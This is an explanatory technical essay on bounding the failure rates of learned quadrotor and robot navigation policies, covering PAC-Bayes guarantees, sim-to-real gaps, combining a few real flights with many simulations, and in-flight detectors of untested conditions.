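Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, applied the idea to robots, extending a conference paper from 2018. Training returns a probability distribution *P* over policies, and the robot draws one policy from *P* for each new environment. The developers must choose a starting distribution *P*₀ before they see the training environments. With probability 1 − δ, the average failure rate in new environments is then at most

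training failure rate + √((KL(*P*, *P*₀) + ln(2√*N*/δ)) / (2*N*))

Here *N* is the number of training environments, and KL(*P*, *P*₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved *P* from *P*₀. A policy that memorises its training layouts has a low failure rate on those layouts but a large divergence. Majumdar and colleagues minimise the sum of the two terms, then calculate the final bound with a tighter version of the formula.

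Reusing the training layouts gives a looser bound on the failure rate than testing on fresh ones. Suppose the developers choose one of 100 policies, each given equal prior probability, and it never fails in 1,000 training layouts. At 99% confidence, the tighter PAC-Bayes formula gives an upper bound of 1.3%, while a fresh batch of 1,000 clean runs would give 0.46%. A Bonferroni correction for 100 policies, applied to the training layouts, also gives a lower bound than PAC-Bayes, at 0.9%. PAC-Bayes is more useful for neural networks, whose weights vary continuously, because Bonferroni needs a countable list of candidates.

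Majumdar and colleagues compared their bounds with the failure rates of a simulated ground robot among 20 to 40 cylinders. They measured those rates in 100,000 new environments.

| Training environments | Upper bound on failures (99% confidence) | Measured failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The bound holds only if the new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. A second version allows the distribution to change by a limited amount. In a test with varying obstacle sizes and 5,000 training environments, the bound rose from 7.0% for the original distribution to 19.7% for any distribution within a set distance of it. The measured failure rate on the larger obstacles was 8.2%. Developers have to specify the distance, which is difficult if they know little about where the system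 will be used.

The drone experiment used a Parrot Swing, a 75 g cross between a quadrotor and a fixed-wing aircraft. It flew at 2 m/s for five seconds between large cylinders in a netted area. Its policy was a random choice among 100 simple steering rules, rather than a neural network. The aircraft had no obstacle sensor, so a computer used positions from a motion-capture system to calculate what a depth sensor would have measured. After training in 1,000 simulated environments, the guaranteed success rate was 88.6% with 99% confidence. (Princeton University's *Machine learning guarantees robots’ performance in unknown territory* gives 88.4%.) In real flight, 18 of 20 trials succeeded.

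Twenty flights are too few to confirm the guaranteed rate, although 90% is close to it. Two failures in 20 give a 95% upper bound of 28% on the failure rate, so the flights alone show only that the success rate is at least 72%. A policy with a true success rate of 80% would do at least as well in 21% of such tests. If the true rate is 90%, the developers would need more than 1,400 flights to confirm a rate of 88.6%. The formula also doesn't apply to the real flights, because their physics differs from that of the simulated training environments.

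*Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (Veer and Majumdar, 2020) extended the method to neural networks that receive depth images and choose among prepared manoeuvres. Veer and Majumdar used part of the training data to find a good *P*₀ and the rest to calculate the bound. The guaranteed success rates were between 75% and 80% for a simulated drone among obstacles and a simulated four-legged robot on rough ground. Majumdar told Princeton University that even 95% "probably isn't good enough" for a drone in a real environment.

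Later work such as *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* instead bounds the performance of a finished policy from fresh trials. This is usually a better choice than PAC-Bayes when simulators are fast and layouts are random. Layouts can also be scarce, as with scans of real buildings. With 94 sites, the PAC-Bayes upper bound on the failure rate can't fall below 6.1% at 95% confidence. Training on half the sites and testing once on each of the others gives a bound of 6.2% at the same confidence if no run fails, so PAC-Bayes is worthwhile only if training on all 94 sites produces a clearly better policy.

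### Options for the window policy

The table compares what each method could do for a window policy that uses a camera.

| Method | What the result would cover | What the developers would assume | What they would still have to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability analysis | Every window position and starting state in a chosen range | The model includes all relevant motion, and the controller's input errors stay within set limits | The camera network's errors and the model's match to the real vehicle |
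| Contracts | Windows and conditions in the proportions the simulator draws them | The sensors and motors meet their specifications in rated conditions | All other conditions, and the specifications themselves |
| Interval model of perception | A new building, to the extent that the model fits | The controller and equations of motion are known | The network's errors in each new building |
| PAC-Bayes training | The average over new windows from the training distribution | Windows in use follow the same distribution | Other distributions and real flight |

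A policy that turns images directly into thrust and rotation commands is hard to divide into contracts. If one network instead estimates the window's position and a separate controller steers, the developers could try to prove that the quadrotor clears the wall whenever the estimate is accurate to within, say, 5 cm. They would then need evidence of how often the network is that accurate.

Suppose the proof and this evidence together covered the middle 60% of window positions. The developers could then make all 100 runs in the outer 40%, and if none failed, the upper bound on the overall failure probability would fall from 2.95% to 1.2% (0.4 × 2.95%). But if the evidence about the network were wrong, no run would reveal it. Moving 20 of the runs to the middle would raise the bound only to 1.5%, and would probably expose any mistake that causes collisions in more than about 14% of the middle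 positions.

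## How far do simulated results carry over to real flight?

A bound from simulated runs applies to real flight only after developers add an allowance for the simulator's errors, and they need real flights to find out how large it must be. The three quadrotor studies in this section include only 12 to 22 real attempts per policy. So few attempts can reveal a serious fault, but they can't show that a small allowance is enough.

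### Where simulation and flight differ

A quadrotor's rotors push air downwards, and nearby surfaces disturb the flow. A rotor produces more thrust at the same speed when it is just above a surface, and suction pulls it upwards when it is just below one. Beside a wall, air can circulate back into the rotors on one side and tilt the vehicle. A quadrotor flying through a window with 10 cm to spare on each side may experience all of these effects within a fraction of a second. A simulator that uses only the basic equations of motion leaves them out, because it calculates thrust as if the vehicle were in open air.

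Motor and communication delays can also be longer in flight than in simulation. Ou, Lopez and colleagues (2026) avoided one such timing mismatch in *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* by training their policy at 13.3 decisions per second, the most their quadrotor's chip could make.

As a quadrotor's battery drains, the same throttle setting produces less thrust. A lithium-polymer cell supplies about 4.2 V when full and about 3.5 V when nearly empty. At a given throttle, rotor speed is roughly proportional to voltage, and thrust to the square of rotor speed. Thrust is therefore about 30% lower at the end of a flight, unless the autopilot compensates.

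Simulated camera images can also differ from real ones. Ou and colleagues use an event camera, which reports brightness changes at each pixel instead of complete pictures. In their training simulator, 15% of the pixels in a frame were active. A more detailed simulator gave 25% in plain rooms and 54% in rooms with patterned walls and floors, and a recording from a real flight gave 66%. The policy succeeded in 25 of 30 simulated runs in the plain rooms and 21 of 30 in the patterned ones. That difference could be chance, but a policy that received exact distances instead of events lost only one run.

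Real tests, like simulated ones, can easily leave out state-estimation error. Tan and colleagues used Vicon, a motion-capture system with fixed cameras, to locate the vehicle in flight, and gave their policy the obstacles' positions in advance. Their flights tested the policy with real motors, aerodynamics and delays, but not whether the vehicle could locate itself or the obstacles with its own sensors.

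A change in the layouts is a separate problem. With *p* for the chance of drawing each layout and *f* for the chance of a collision on it, the simulated failure probability is Σ *pf*. In use, layouts come from some other distribution *p*′, and the real vehicle collides with some other probability *f*′. The total change splits into two parts:

Σ *p*′*f*′ − Σ *pf* = Σ (*p*′ − *p*)*f* + Σ *p*′(*f*′ − *f*)

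The first sum on the right is the effect of the different layouts, which the developers can estimate by reweighting the runs they already have. The second sum is the sim-to-real gap, which they can estimate only from real flights.

The window policy that fails 40% of the time in the outer 5% of the range has a failure rate of 12% in the building where 30% of windows lie in that band. If real airflow raises the failure rate in the band to 50%, the building's rate rises to 15%, a sim-to-real gap of 3 percentage points. With uniformly placed windows, the same airflow would add only half a percentage point. Developers who measure the gap on one set of layouts can therefore underestimate it for another.

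### Adding the simulator's error to the bound

Suppose that, for the same policy and layout distribution, the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α. After 100 simulated runs without a failure, the simulated failure probability is at most 2.95% at 95% confidence. If α is 5 percentage points, the real failure probability is at most 2.95% + 5%, or about 8%, at the same confidence.

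| Simulated runs, all clean | Bound if α = 0 | Bound if α = 1% | Bound if α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.95% | 7.95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

More runs reduce only the simulated part of the bound. If α is 5%, a million runs lower the total bound from 8% to 5%, and more simulation can't lower it further.

The developers could instead keep the original bound and accept less confidence. Vincent and colleagues analyse both options. With an α of 1%, showing that the real failure probability is at most 2.95% requires a simulated probability of at most 1.95%, which 100 clean runs support with 86% confidence. With an α of 2%, the confidence is 61%. Once α reaches 2.95%, the runs no longer support the claim.

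Expressing the gap as a ratio, for example that real collisions are at most three times as frequent as simulated ones, implies that a policy that never collides in simulation never collides in flight. This is false if the simulator leaves out gusts that can push the vehicle into the wall. More simulated runs of such a policy would lower the bound on its real collision rate towards zero, even though gusts could still cause collisions.

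Measuring α takes many flights. Suppose the developers draw 59 windows from the same distribution, build them and fly through all of them without a collision. By the exact bound, the real failure probability is at most 5%, with 95% confidence. If the developers instead use these flights to set α to 5% and add the simulated bound, they get a weaker claim. The bound rises to 8%, and their confidence falls to 90% because either part could be false.

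The simulated batch is more useful if α comes from flights with something other than the policy being tested, such as an earlier version of it. Each new version then needs only a new simulated batch, provided that its gap between simulation and real flight is no larger than the earlier version's. Developers have to justify that assumption, because two policies can respond differently to the same simulator error.

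### From one simulator to another, and then to flight

Tan and colleagues' study separates the effect of new layouts from the effect of new physics. They trained their policy at speeds of up to 1 m/s in a simulated room with four upright cylinders, each 70 cm in radius and at least 1.4 m from the next. The policy had a collision rate of 0.44% in new layouts of the same kind.

They then made the layouts denser in the same simulator, with eight cylinders as little as 50 cm apart. The policy still reached the goal in 99.0% of 2,112 scenarios, but in 5% of the scenarios the vehicle's centre went at least 19 cm into an obstacle. The collision rate was therefore at least 5%, more than eleven times the earlier rate. A rival policy had never collided in the original 10,240 scenarios. In the denser ones, it reached the goal in only 58.3% and went at least 38 cm into an obstacle in 5%.

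The next test compared 100 trajectories using Gazebo and the PX4 autopilot, where the vehicle went much deeper into the obstacles. Tan and colleagues say the two simulators agreed closely on how well the vehicle followed its target speed, since the penalty for deviating from it rose by only 13%. But the vehicle's positions in the two simulators typically differed by 37 cm, a large difference in a narrow corridor.

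The published averages also show that the intrusions were common. An intrusion can't be negative, so if *n* trajectories have a mean intrusion *m* and a standard deviation *s*, the number with any intrusion at all is at least

*n* × *m*² / (*m*² + *s*²)

This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For the deepest intrusion in Gazebo, *m* was 18.8 mm and *s* was 21.7 mm, so at least 43 of the 100 trajectories entered an obstacle. In the original simulator, the figures were 0.1 mm and 1.2 mm, which a single trajectory with a 12 mm intrusion would produce. The collision rate therefore rose from perhaps 1% to at least 43%. If Gazebo were the real world, α would be at least 40 percentage points.

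Most of these collisions were shallow, and none was deeper than 10 cm. Enlarging the obstacles in the policy's input would probably prevent such collisions in an open room, but a policy that needs an extra 10 cm on every side can't fly through a window that leaves it only 10 cm of clearance.

Tan and colleagues first repeated a tenth of the Gazebo cases on the real quadrotor and recorded no intrusions in ten flights. That result gives an upper bound of 26% on the collision rate. If the risk were 43% per flight, the chance of ten flights without an intrusion would be only 0.4%. Unless the ten cases were unusually easy, Gazebo was harsher on this policy than real flight was, so a more detailed simulator is not necessarily more accurate.

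The last test was a continuous circuit around four cylinders, each with a radius of 71 cm, with a narrowest corridor of 1.01 m. The quadrotor flew 12 legs between points on a ring and reached every goal. Eleven legs were free of collisions, and on the other the vehicle went up to 8 cm into an obstacle. The centre of a quadrotor can't enter a solid column, so this distance must refer to the cylinders in the policy's input, which the physical obstacles only represented.

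One failure in 12 legs gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 34% on the failure rate, if the legs are independent. They probably aren't, because each leg starts with the position, speed and battery charge left by the previous one, and all 12 pass the same four obstacles. If the correlation between legs is 0.1, the design effect is 2.1, and the 12 legs give about as much information as six independent ones. A second lap would add little, because the same leg would probably fail again. The bound also applies only to legs on this course.

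### Two comparisons with few flights

*Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) compares two policies in simulation and in flight. Both learned by imitating a controller that knew where the obstacles were. One was trained with the paper's own method, MPC-SafeGIL, which pushes the controller towards obstacles during the demonstrations so that the policy also learns how to recover. The other, the baseline, learned from undisturbed demonstrations. The vehicle was a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, with eight distance sensors and a sensor that estimates velocity from the apparent movement of the ground below.

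In simulation, the researchers started each policy from 100 equally spaced positions along one side of a fixed obstacle course. They then built a physical copy of the course and flew each policy from 12 positions.

| Policy | Safe simulated runs | Safe flights |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41 of 100 | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| MPC-SafeGIL | 73 of 100 | 9 of 12 (75%) |

Qiu and colleagues report that the baseline's safety rate dropped from 41% in simulation to 25% in real flight (three successes in 12), while their own method stayed consistent. With so few flights, the evidence for either statement is weak. If the baseline's rate in real flight were still 41%, three or fewer successes in 12 would occur 20% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for three in 12 runs from 5% to 57%, so the rate in real flight could be higher than in simulation. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 41% to 25% would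 have required about 55 flights.

The claim of consistency has the same problem. If MPC-SafeGIL's real success rate had dropped to 50%, it would still achieve nine or more successes 7% of the time. The difference between the two policies is better supported. If both had the same real success rate, a split at least this favourable to MPC-SafeGIL would occur only 2% of the time.

Some of the baseline's failures may not have been collisions. Qiu and colleagues report that it repeatedly backed away from an obstacle and then flew backwards indefinitely, even when the way ahead was clear. The real flights began from a hover, whereas the demonstrations began at 1 m/s, so part of any gap between simulated and real results may come from the starting conditions rather than the physics.

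Ou and colleagues flew their event-camera policy on a 56 g Crazyflie that did all its sensing and computing on board. A flight counted as a success only if the vehicle reached the goal without touching anything.

| Arena | Successful flights | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poles and boxes | 5 of 5 | 45% |
| Longer course with block towers, plants and screens | 5 of 6 | 58% |
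| Compact course with tight passages | 4 of 6 | 73% |
| All three | 14 of 17 | 40% |

The order is plausible but could be due to chance. If the first and third arenas were equally difficult, both failures in those 11 flights would occur in the third arena 27% of the time. The combined bound applies only to this mix of three arenas.

The policy failed at similar rates in simulation and in real flight, in 17% of 30 runs in the plain simulated rooms and 18% of 17 flights. With so few trials, though, the real failure rate could be roughly 20 percentage points higher than the simulated one. The 20 real flights in the PAC-Bayes experiment have the same limitation. Studies of this size can show that a policy works outside the simulator, but they can't justify an α of 5%.

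Ou and colleagues also changed the network between its first tests and the real flights, rounding its weights to 8-bit numbers to fit it on the chip. The rounded version succeeded in 19 of 30 simulated runs in the patterned rooms, compared with 21 for the original. The difference is minor here, but developers can remove this part of the gap between simulation and flight by running the simulated batch with the version that will fly.

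### Combining a few flights with many simulations

Developers can learn more from a small number of flights by simulating the same layouts and comparing each flight with its simulated counterpart. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents the general method, which uses a few trusted measurements to correct a large number of easily generated predictions. Applied to a quadrotor, the method uses flight results to correct the results of many simulated runs.

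Suppose the developers fly and simulate *n* layouts and simulate another *N* layouts without flying them. They estimate the real failure rate by taking the average result of the *N* simulated runs and adding the average of (real − simulated) over the *n* pairs. The second average corrects the simulator's bias, so the estimate is right on average however poor the simulator is. Its variance is

σ²(sim)/*N* + σ²(real − sim)/*n*

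where each σ² is the variance of a single result. The flights alone would give σ²(real)/*n*. Since *N* can be very large, the first term almost disappears, and the simulator helps if the differences within pairs vary less than the real results do. The approximate 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

As an example, take an early version of the window policy that fails in 30% of flights and 25% of simulated runs. In 8% of pairs only the flight fails, and in 3% only the simulated run does. The variance of one real result is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the variance of one difference is 0.11 − 0.05² = 0.1075. With 60 pairs and 10,000 further simulated runs:

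- Flights alone: 0.21/60 = 0.0035, a typical error of 5.9 percentage points
- Combined: 0.1875/10,000 + 0.1075/60 = 0.0018, a typical error of 4.3 points

The 60 flights are then worth about 116 flights without simulation.

The savings reported so far are smaller. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) introduced SureSim, which applies the method to robots. They tested it on a robot arm that picks up toy kitchen items, using 60 paired trials, each scored between 0 and 1. SureSim narrowed the confidence interval for one policy from 0.187 to 0.160, which saved just over 25% of the real trials. It saved just over 20% for a second policy.

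For the first policy, the variances were 0.104 for the real scores and 0.054 for the differences, so the simple formula would predict a saving of about 40%. That formula relies on a normal approximation, while Badithela and colleagues used wider intervals whose guarantee holds for any number of trials. To help the pairs agree, they used the same random seeds in both settings and, for each real run, averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different starting positions.

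The MetaFine framework in *Beyond Binary Success* (which shares its main title with the paper on sequential comparisons) uses the same method for a robot arm that grasps a letter-shaped block. One policy succeeded in 65% of 300 real trials. Three separate sets of 20 real trials gave estimates of its success rate of 75%, 55% and 75%. Correcting these estimates with 1,000 simulated trials changed them to 70%, 66% and 71%.

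This improvement is probably partly luck. The real and simulated results disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs, so the variance of the differences was about 0.31, compared with 0.22 for the real results. According to the formula, the simulations should have made the estimates slightly less precise, with a typical error of about 12 percentage points for 20 pairs. The disagreements in each direction must have cancelled out to a similar degree in all three sets.

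### When real failures are very rare

SureSim did not reduce the number of real trials needed to evaluate a policy with an average real score of 98%. The variance was 0.014 for the real scores and 0.029 for the differences between paired real and simulated scores, so the 60 pairs gave only about as much information as 29 real trials. The policy sometimes failed in simulation and sometimes on the real robot, but rarely on the same objects.

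When failures are rare, simulation helps only if more than half of the layouts that fail in simulation also fail in flight. This is because the differences between real and simulated results must have a smaller variance than the real results. For rare failures, the variance of the real results is close to the real failure rate, *r*, and the variance of the differences is close to the share of pairs that disagree. If *s* is the simulated failure rate and *b* is the share of layouts that fail in both, the share that disagree is (*r* − *b*) + (*s* − *b*), which is smaller than *r* only if *b* is more than half of *s*.

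The developers of the window policy would struggle to check this. If the policy fails in 1% of flights, 100 flights contain one failure on average, which is too few to estimate how often the two kinds coincide. *PPI++* (2023) adds a parameter that moves the estimate from the combined method towards the real data alone when the predictions are less useful. This can keep a poor simulator from making the estimate much worse, but it can't make the simulator's predictions more informative.

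The simple formula is misleading when no flight fails. Suppose the developers make 59 paired flights without a failure in either setting, and 10 of another 10,000 simulated runs end in a collision. The paired differences are all zero, so their measured variance is also zero, and the formula gives a failure rate of 0.1%, plus or minus 0.06 percentage points. This is the same error as using the normal approximation after a batch with no failures and getting a bound of zero.

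No better formula can solve this without further assumptions. If gusts that the simulator leaves out caused a collision in 4.9% of flights, 59 real flights would still have a 5.2% chance of all being collision-free, and the simulated results would not change. A method that reported a bound below 4.9% after every collision-free set of 59 flights would therefore be wrong more than 5% of the time. To report a smaller bound than the flights alone support, the developers need some other reason to believe that the gap is small, such as the prior confidence that Zhao and colleagues use.

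Near misses are more common than collisions, so paired trials can measure their rate with fewer flights. If 10% of flights pass within 5 cm of the window frame and the simulator predicts most of them, the developers can estimate that share well with a moderate number of flights. Estimating the collision rate from near misses still requires an assumption about how clearances are distributed below 5 cm.

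### Replaying real flights in simulation

A log of a real flight can help to locate the cause of a gap. The developers can replay it in three ways, each of which tests a different part of the system:

- They can pass the recorded sensor readings through the policy and compare its commands with the reference ones. Ou and colleagues did this with camera frames from their flights, and the network on the chip reproduced the reference commands with a correlation of 1.00. This shows that the software runs correctly, but it does not test the simulator.
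- They can send the recorded commands to the simulated vehicle and compare its path with the real one. Any difference must come from the physics, the delays or the starting state. The paths drift apart over time even with small errors, so short segments are more informative than whole flights.
- They can start the simulation from a recorded state and let the policy fly on from there. This tests everything together, including how the policy reacts to simulated sensor readings.

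Qiu and colleagues used the third method on a flight in which the baseline hit an obstacle. They started the simulation from a point just before the collision, and the simulated vehicle avoided the obstacle. They conclude that differences between simulation and reality caused the crash. The main differences they name are the vehicle's dynamics, sensor noise, imperfect actuation and obstacle shapes.

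If a real crash is replayed once in simulation and the vehicle avoids the obstacle, this is only weak evidence that the simulator is missing something. Close to an obstacle, an error of a centimetre in the recorded state can determine whether the vehicle collides. A stronger test would repeat the replay from many slightly different starting states and include flights that ended without a crash. If the simulated vehicle avoids the obstacle from nearly all of these states, the simulator is probably missing something. If it collides from about half of them, the crash may have been an ordinary borderline case.

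Developers can also use logs to correct the simulator, for example by adjusting the delay until simulated and real paths match. They then need new flights to measure the remaining gap, because the simulator has been tuned to the old ones, just as a policy is tuned to its training layouts.

### Detecting conditions outside the tested range

A detector can signal during flight when conditions differ from those in the test. The simplest kind checks measured values against fixed limits. If the developers tested windows up to 1 m from the nominal point in still air, the quadrotor can be programmed not to attempt a window at 1.3 m, or not to start in wind.

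For inputs without obvious limits, such as images, a detector scores how unusual each input is. Suppose the developers record the highest score in each of 100 test runs and set the alarm at the fifth-highest of these values. A new run drawn in the same way then has at most a 5 in 101 chance of setting off the alarm, whichever score the detector uses. But at 5% per window, a route with 20 windows would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

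The limit also doesn't cover the share of dangerous situations the detector misses. To estimate that share, the developers need examples of failures. Vincent and colleagues mention work that guarantees a limit on it by calibrating fault detectors on recorded unsafe trajectories. With 19 independent unsafe runs, for example, an alarm set at the lowest of their scores would miss at most one new unsafe run in 20 on average. The guarantee covers only failures of the same kind as those in the recordings, which is a serious restriction if the aim is to catch new kinds of failure.

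Unusual conditions are not always dangerous. Ou and colleagues' real camera frames had more than four times as many active pixels as their training frames. A detector that compared the two would probably have raised an alarm on every flight, yet 14 of the 17 flights succeeded. In Qiu and colleagues' flights, however, one of the baseline's recurring failures was flying backwards without stopping. Its training data contained few examples of backward flight, so an alarm based on velocity would have had a good chance of catching this failure.

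The onboard computer can detect some errors in the simulator's physics during flight. At each step, it predicts the next velocity from the current command and compares it with the sensor measurements. A steady difference suggests a force that the simulator leaves out, such as wind or air flowing back from a wall. Near a window, however, the warning may come too late, because a quadrotor flying at 3 m/s that brakes by tilting 30° needs about 80 cm to stop, plus the distance it covers before it reacts.

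Other changes are visible only over many flights. If 30% of the building's windows are in the outer band instead of 5%, each window is still within the tested range and sets off no alarm, but a running count would reveal the change. If the true share were 5%, the chance of finding 12 or more of the first 40 windows in the band would be less than one in a million. The developers could then reweight their simulated results, or stop flights until they have tested more windows in that band.

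A detector also changes the system that the developers have to test. If the quadrotor brakes and hovers after an alarm, the braking can cause a collision, particularly inside a window frame. The simulated flights therefore have to include the detector and the stopping manoeuvre. They also have to include some windows and gusts outside the permitted range, to check that the alarm comes in time.
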